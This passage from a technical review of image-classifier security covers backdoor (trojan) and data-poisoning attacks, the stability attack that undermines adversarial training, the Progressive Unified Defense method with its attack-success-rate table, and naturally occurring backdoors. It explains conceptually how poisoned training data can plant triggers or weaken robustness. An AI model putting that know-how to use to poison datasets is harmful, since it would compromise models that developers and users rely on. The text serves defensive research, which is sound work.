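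In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues report more limits. Spatial training stopped patch triggers on mislabelled pictures at most poison rates, but not at 10%. They argue that an attacker can rarely alter so much of the data. This argument is reasonable for pictures scraped from many websites, but not for a dataset that the attacker supplies. Stopping another whole-picture trigger, a faint wave pattern, required training with an L∞ limit of 12/255, which reduced clean accuracy to about 78%.

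### Poison that targets robustness itself

An attacker can also alter training pictures, without planting a trigger, so that adversarial training produces a network that looks accurate on clean pictures but resists test-time attacks poorly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, call this a stability attack.

They prove that the poisoning works in a simple statistical model with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each weak feature averages 0.1 in the direction of the correct class, and a test-time attacker can shift every feature by 0.2. A network adversarially trained on clean data learns to ignore the weak features, because the attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1. The poisoner shifts every weak feature in the training data by 0.2 towards the correct class, to 0.3. Even after a training attack of 0.2, these features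 average 0.1 in the right direction, so the network learns to use them. On unpoisoned test data, where they average only 0.1 before the attack, the attacker can reverse them.

A larger training limit solves the problem, and in this example 0.3 is enough. Tao, Feng and colleagues prove that twice the poisoner's limit is always enough if training finds the best classifier. In practice, they recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poisoner's limit. The attack assumes that someone can alter the whole training set, so it mainly concerns developers who use a dataset released by a single organisation they don't trust.

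### Repairing both weaknesses at once

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) use adversarial examples to find and remove trojans. They ran untargeted attacks, which try to cause any mistake, on CIFAR-10 networks. The wrong answers from a clean network were spread almost evenly over the other classes, but a trojaned network classified more than 40% of the altered images as the attacker's target class. The result held for several triggers and datasets.

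The altered pictures also resembled triggered ones inside the network. For a patch trojan, the average distance between the features of the two groups was 0.97, compared with 2.09 between pictures altered to fool the trojaned network and pictures altered to fool a clean one. Abad and colleagues likewise report that ordinary PGD aimed at the target class can shift features in the same direction as the trigger. Niu and colleagues' comparison with a clean network strengthens their evidence, because it shows that the preference for the target class comes from the trojan.

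For a linear classifier, they prove that a large part of the most damaging small change to a picture lies along the trigger pattern. The proof assumes that clean pictures vary in only some of the possible directions, which also gives a linear classifier spare capacity for a trojan.

If adversarial examples resemble triggered pictures, then fine-tuning on them with correct labels should weaken the trojan. Niu and colleagues do this with a clean set equal to about 5% of the training data, followed by fine-tuning on the unaltered pictures to restore clean accuracy. They call this adversarial fine-tuning. Their full method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), can start from a set that contains some poisoned pictures:

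1. Use an existing filter to remove pictures that look poisoned.
2. Fine-tune the network on adversarial versions of the remaining pictures, then on the unaltered ones.
3. Average its parameters with those from earlier rounds to get a more stable network, the teacher.
4. Compare the answers of the teacher and the original trojaned network, and remove the pictures on which they disagree most. Then run the filter again.
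5. Train the network to stop giving the poisoned labels to the removed pictures, and repeat from step 2.

Comparing the two networks' answers improved the filtering. Of the 500 patch-poisoned pictures in the set, the existing filter found 488 and the full method found 499.

The table shows ASR in per cent on ten ImageNet classes. PUD used a partly poisoned set, while the other defences used clean pictures.

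| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Adversarial fine-tuning | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.17 | 95.84 | 2.96 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
| Blended | 97.90 | 7.49 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Wave pattern | 99.91 | 63.56 | 3.86 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Input-aware | 88.53 | 6.50 | 2.74 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| WaNet | 86.06 | 1.29 | 3.87 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

PUD reduced clean accuracy by about 2.4 points on average, much less than Gao and colleagues' combined training did on CIFAR-10. Its lead over adversarial neuron pruning is small in absolute terms. Pruning also reduced ASR to below 5% here, but trojans came back after pruning in the retraining test, so a low ASR doesn't show that PUD removes trojans more completely than pruning does.

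Robust accuracy rose as PUD repeated its steps, which supports the claim that one procedure can help against both adversarial attacks and trojans. Niu and colleagues measured robust accuracy only against PGD-based attacks, the kind they used in training, so their experiment covers unknown triggers but not unseen test-time attacks. Casper and colleagues tested both but provided less evidence on whether the trojans were gone.

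### Trojans that nobody planted

A network can also respond to a trigger even if its training data was not poisoned. Tao and colleagues found 315 such weaknesses, which they call natural backdoors, in 56 downloaded models. They looked for one fixed rule for altering pictures, such as adding a certain patch, that makes an accurate network assign most pictures to the same wrong class while people still recognise the original subject.

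This differs from an ordinary adversarial example because the same rule works on many pictures and the change can be plainly visible. The rule may produce a different pattern for each picture. A generated pattern that varied in shape and position made one normally trained ImageNet network classify every tested cat as a bird.

Natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. The natural trigger that made a network assign most ImageNet validation pictures to one class covered 0.9% of the picture, while the trigger planted in a poisoned network covered 4.6%. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's architecture and training procedure. They cite earlier work showing that training against small changes to pictures does little to remove these weaknesses.

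Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses. This is a failure if a scanner is meant to find any weakness an attacker can exploit, but not if it is meant to detect tampering, because a natural trigger would then be a false alarm.

Natural triggers are another reason to include never-trojaned networks in tests of trojan removal, because a patch that fools a network after a defence may have nothing to do with the planted trojan. Someone who only wants a secure classifier, though, needs it to resist both kinds of patch.

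Tao and colleagues report that retraining can remove the natural backdoors they studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. The retraining relies on their own methods for finding backdoors, so it may leave triggers that those methods miss. A stronger test would search the retrained networks with a different method and include visible attacks such as those in ImageNet-UA.
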